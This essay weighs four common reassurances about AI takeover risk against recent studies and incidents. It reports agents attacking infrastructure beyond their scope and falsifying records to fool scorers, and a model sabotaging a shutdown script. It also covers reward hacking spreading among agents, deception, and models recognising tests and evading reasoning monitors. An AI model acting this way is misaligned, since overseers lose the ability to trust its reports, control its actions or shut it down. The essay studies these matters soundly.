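Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, divides the most serious version of the problem into two claims. The first is that superintelligent AI agents might become able to disempower humanity permanently, and the second is that they might be motivated to do it. Carlsmith asks people who doubt the first claim to consider separately how worried they would be if it were true. Three common reassurances address the second claim: that machines have no drives of their own, that greater intelligence brings better values, and that AI models already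 understand what people want. A fourth, that people can switch off a machine that misbehaves, addresses the first claim.

### Machines without drives

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker traces the urge to dominate to natural selection in one species of primate, and sees no reason to expect it in every intelligent system. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue similarly in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct that could lead to a wish to dominate. This argument would apply even to conscious machines, unlike Searle's argument that unconscious machines have no desires.

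The strongest version of the argument is that machines will have goals, but only the ones people give them, and that nobody has a good reason to build a machine whose goal is power.

The standard reply is that survival and resources are useful for almost any goal. Steve Omohundro gave it in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012, and Russell also made it to Brooks. Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or carry on, which lets it choose among four others. If its goal ranks the five outcomes in a random order, there is a four in five chance that reaching the top-ranked one requires carrying on. With most of these goals, the agent therefore does best by staying switched on, although none of them mentions survival. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans* makes the same point about animals, which often dominate others to get food or mates.

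This reply also has a weakness, because developers don't pick goals at random, just as they don't pick a network's weights at random. They can train an agent to prefer to stop when told. LeCun has similarly answered that designers can build safeguards into a machine's objective and add more when they find problems.

That makes the argument testable. If it is right, AI agents doing ordinary tasks under ordinary safeguards shouldn't seek access or power that nobody gave them.

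Some have. The 1,200 agents in Suleyman's account belonged to OpenAI, which invited outside researchers to study what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found in six days at the company. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag" as proof, but some of the tasks had been made impossible by mistake. The agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another, and set up the message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the program that scored their work operated. In an AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 66 in acquiring shared infrastructure or credentials more generally.

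Nobody had built in a drive to collect credentials. A defender of the original argument could say that training had built in persistence, but developers want persistent agents, so the argument would then offer little reassurance.

The same records are evidence against an animal-like survival instinct. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own chance of success, because the results would help the others. One agent considering this reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that values its own continuation only as a means to something else would reason this way. But helping the other agents wasn't part of its task either, and neither side of the debate had predicted that agents would do so.

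A more famous piece of evidence is weaker. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton concluded from one of Anthropic's tests that chatbots "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI?* (2026) points out that the chatbot had been instructed to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. It was then given a fictional company email which said that it was being shut down because the company had lost interest in that goal, and which explained how it could copy itself to another server. A chatbot that copies itself under those conditions may just be following extreme instructions.

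The frequency of unprompted misbehaviour is harder to establish. A METR report from May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but we can't tell from this count how often agents behave like this. Scientific American reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 actions outside the intended scope in 122 test runs with seven models. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. Most runs went as intended, but 8% would be a lot for a system that runs thousands of times a day.

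### Does intelligence bring better values?

Some people expect very intelligent machines to be good. The strongest version of this view holds that there are moral truths, that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover them, and that discovering them would motivate it to act on them.

The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of every score in a chess program that picks the highest-scoring move, the program will try to lose, and it will be just as good at looking ahead. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that bad goals are likely.

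Pinker's argument about drives relies on something close to orthogonality. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes him as writing that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself". Anyone who accepts this can't also count on intelligence to supply good goals, so combining the two reassurances doesn't make a stronger case.

Some philosophers object to the thesis because they believe that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being at least somewhat motivated not to do it. If they are right, a machine that knew the moral truth would have some motivation to act on it. But that motivation might be weak, as it is in many people who think they ought to give more to charity but don't. A machine might also be very good at planning without making moral judgements at all.

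In 2022, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that warnings about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass us is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having, while the orthogonality thesis is about skill in reaching whatever goal one already has. A machine that can think about anything could presumably think about its own goals and change them.

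This is a good objection to treating the thesis as true by definition. But an agent that can question a goal won't necessarily give it up. If a man who loves his children asks whether he ought to, he will probably decide using his existing values, which include loving his children. A machine that examined its goals might keep them for a similar reason.

The argument about moral truth also has a gap that doesn't depend on orthogonality. A machine that discovered the correct morality might override its developers whenever they were wrong. That could be a good outcome, but the machine wouldn't be aligned with what they intended.

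If greater intelligence reliably improved behaviour, more capable models should misbehave less. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September, is evidence against this. OpenAI expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

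Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

Two models from one company count against the idea that capability automatically improves behaviour. They don't prove that it makes behaviour worse, and other models have improved in some respects. A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues also counts against the idea. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This small amount of training changed the model's behaviour much more than its capabilities.

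### Knowing what people want and doing it

An old worry is that AI will take instructions too literally, like the genies in the fairy tales Wiener cited. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker found it absurd that an AI could be brilliant enough to rewire brains and still cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Experience with language models has mostly supported him. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 understood ordinary moral judgements well enough to make one part of the problem, telling good outcomes from bad ones, much easier than some researchers had expected.

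Models' understanding of what people want is real progress. Developers can now ask a model whether users would mind if it deleted a database, which is much easier than listing everything it should leave alone. But understanding is a capability that people can use for or against someone. Con artists, for example, need to understand what their victims want. Rob Bensinger of MIRI made this point in the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care*.

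The claim that understanding is enough would be wrong if a system correctly described what people intended and then did something else. METR found agents doing this in the Hugging Face attack. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The agent Großmann quotes also knew the attack was out of scope and carried on. The researchers found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of its task. Across all their transcripts, they found between three and six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none where it tried to.

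Understanding made some difference, but only in rare cases. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. The whole investigation also calls for caution. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they described those agents as often unreliable. The agents on the message board were also a minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, though many of the others may never have found it.

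A controlled experiment can more carefully test the difference between knowing and doing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The agents were instructed not to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

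Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

One explanation is that the agents misunderstood what people wanted and took the acceptance as a sign that the rule no longer applied. Many gave this as their reason. Vaid also checked whether seeing an accepted cheat produced the same internal activity in a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, as being told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where working alone scored 0 and explicit permission scored 1, seeing an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and seeing the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. So acceptance seems to register partly as permission.

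Misunderstanding can't fully explain why agents cheat. In another experiment, the instructions forbade cheating, and an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Still, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat, even though the record showed that it had failed.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after Vaid planted a single cheater, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

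Some of the results are encouraging. In small teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after a second. When the networks moved on to another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. So this kind of cheating isn't inevitable in language models. But Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so one good result doesn't establish that a company's models are safe from it. The tasks were also all programming problems, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted.

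### Switching it off

Every AI system runs on computers that people own and can switch off if the system misbehaves, so perhaps people don't need to solve alignment first. This is a good argument when the system is a single chatbot in a company's data centre.

If the argument that we can switch an AI off worked in general, it would also show that computer worms are harmless. Every computer infected by the WannaCry worm in 2017 had an off switch, but the worm still led English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Some hospitals switched off their computers to protect them, which was part of the disruption.

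An off switch prevents harm only if someone notices the problem in time, knows what to switch off, and is willing to give up what the system does for them. Knight Capital's trading software did its damage in less than an hour, without concealing anything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used their message board for about five days without telling anyone. They also learned to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it checked. These were mostly meant to fool the automated scorer, but they would also have misled people who rely on the records to decide when to intervene.

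The system must also not prevent people from using the switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out when a machine would have a reason to leave its switch alone. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −8. It has three options:

- Act immediately, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8.
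- Switch itself off, for a value of 0.
- Let the user decide. If she stops it exactly when the action would be harmful, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot does best by letting her decide, because she knows something it doesn't. If it were certain the action was worth 10, it would gain nothing by asking. The value of asking also depends on how good her judgement is. If she makes the wrong choice in a fraction e of cases, that value is 6 − 9.2e, which is less than 2.8 once she is wrong more than about 35% of the time.

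This result is useful to people who design AI systems, but it doesn't make alignment unnecessary. The robot in the example cares only about what is good for its user, and giving a robot that goal is most of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. A robot with some other goal would have no such reason to leave the switch alone.

The clearest evidence against the off-switch argument would be a system that stopped people from shutting it down. Tests have produced mild versions of this. In 2025 Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down while it worked through maths problems, and in 7 of 100 runs it sabotaged the shutdown script anyway. The test was artificial, and the model may only have been trying to finish its problems. None of the real incidents described above involved a system that people tried to switch off and couldn't.

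Monitoring has also worked. The UK institute discovered one of its incidents by noticing unusual network traffic. An agent had targeted a real software maintainer, but the maintainer rejected the agent's code, and Scientific American reports that the institute found no evidence of harm.

People are now trying to make off switches more dependable. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a tool the company introduced on 9 November 2026 for tracking and stopping AI workloads. American lawmakers have been pushing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an August article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). These measures are sensible, and they would be unnecessary if having a power supply were enough to guarantee that an AI system could be stopped. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem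 is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Does alignment come mostly by default?

More careful optimists accept that alignment takes work but expect ordinary training to achieve most of it. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope pointed out that developers can read and change every number in a neural network and test it as often as they like, which nobody can do with a child or a dog. They also argued that models learn human values early because those values are everywhere in their training text. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

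Researchers can read every number in a model, but this helps less than it sounds because they still can't explain most of what the numbers do. But the view that alignment comes mostly by default makes a useful prediction. If it is right, developers should be able to remove known failures with fairly little effort, and the improvement should carry over to situations they didn't train for.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, provide the best recent evidence for the claim that alignment is trivial. They had AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small open models. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents tried to improve results on several tests at once, and their score was a geometric mean,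 so a method that failed to help on even one test scored zero.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents made progress on all ten failures they worked on. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's honesty score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If a model started at 40%, the agents would have raised it to 91% and the humans to 52%. The comparison favors the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop their ideas and could not revise them after seeing results.

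In a further trial, training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples brought its scores on the same ten failures close to the released model's. This suggests that some parts of alignment may take surprisingly little training data.

These results cover failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly for that reason, and contrast them with harder problems, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. They also caught the AI research agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for instance by using data from the tests and hiding this from the automated reviewer.

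Good scores can mislead in another way. Großmann cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts describing how safety evaluations work. The models then refused more harmful requests on safety tests, which suggests that a model can score better just by recognising a test.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers what could happen if developers relied on AI to do most alignment research. Even if none of the AIs tried to sabotage the work, they could produce a convincing case for the next model's safety that contained a serious error nobody noticed. For much of alignment research, no test clearly shows whether the work is right. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith considers it an open question how far AI can help people judge such work. He doubts, for example, that it could enable ordinary online workers to evaluate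 new string theory research.

### How hard is the rest?

At the other extreme, MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Its argument has four main steps: AI won't stop at the human level, superintelligent AI will very probably pursue goals, those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and building such a machine with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

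The first step has held up well so far. MIRI gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any person in three days, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 make a ceiling at human level look even less likely. The third step is the crucial one. Goal misgeneralization shows that training can produce the wrong goal, but to conclude that it very probably will, MIRI needs evidence about how training usually turns out in very capable systems. This evidence doesn't exist yet because nobody has built a superintelligence.

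MIRI's researchers have long argued that good behaviour in weak systems gives little evidence about how systems strong enough to overpower us would behave, because a weak system has good reasons to cooperate whatever its goals are. They may well be right. If so, today's misbehaviour is also weaker evidence about superintelligence than it seems, since developers may fix it before systems become that strong.

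MIRI's forecast covers only current methods, so it is more plausible than a claim that no method could ever work. Even someone who thinks the forecast is probably wrong has a good reason for caution, because if it is right, people couldn't learn from the mistake and try again.

Carlsmith takes an intermediate position. He thinks an AI takeover is a serious possibility, but that researchers can work on AI systems' motivations and on restricting and monitoring what they can do. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he grants that alignment could be really easy and need only a little human work, but says he doesn't "want to bank on that."

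The four reassurances are unlikely to be independent, so multiplying their chances of failure would probably understate the risk. A capable system with bad goals could understand what people want, behave well whenever it recognised a test, and give nobody a reason to use the off switch. Suppose someone gives each reassurance a 70% chance of being enough to keep us safe. If the four were independent, the chance that all of them fail would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. If they tend to fail together, it could be much closer to 30%.

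None of these views follows from a general principle. Evolution explains why animals want to dominate, but it doesn't determine what training will produce. Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could be kind or cruel. How well alignment works, and whether it keeps working as systems become more capable, are empirical questions.

The evidence so far rules out the simplest reassurances but is consistent with a wide range of views, from Belrose and Pope's to MIRI's. The two sides might disagree less if both predicted how the next generation of models will behave. However, tests may be becoming less useful for settling the disagreement. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, and was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. The more often models can tell they are being tested, the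 less their good behaviour in tests reveals about how they will behave elsewhere.
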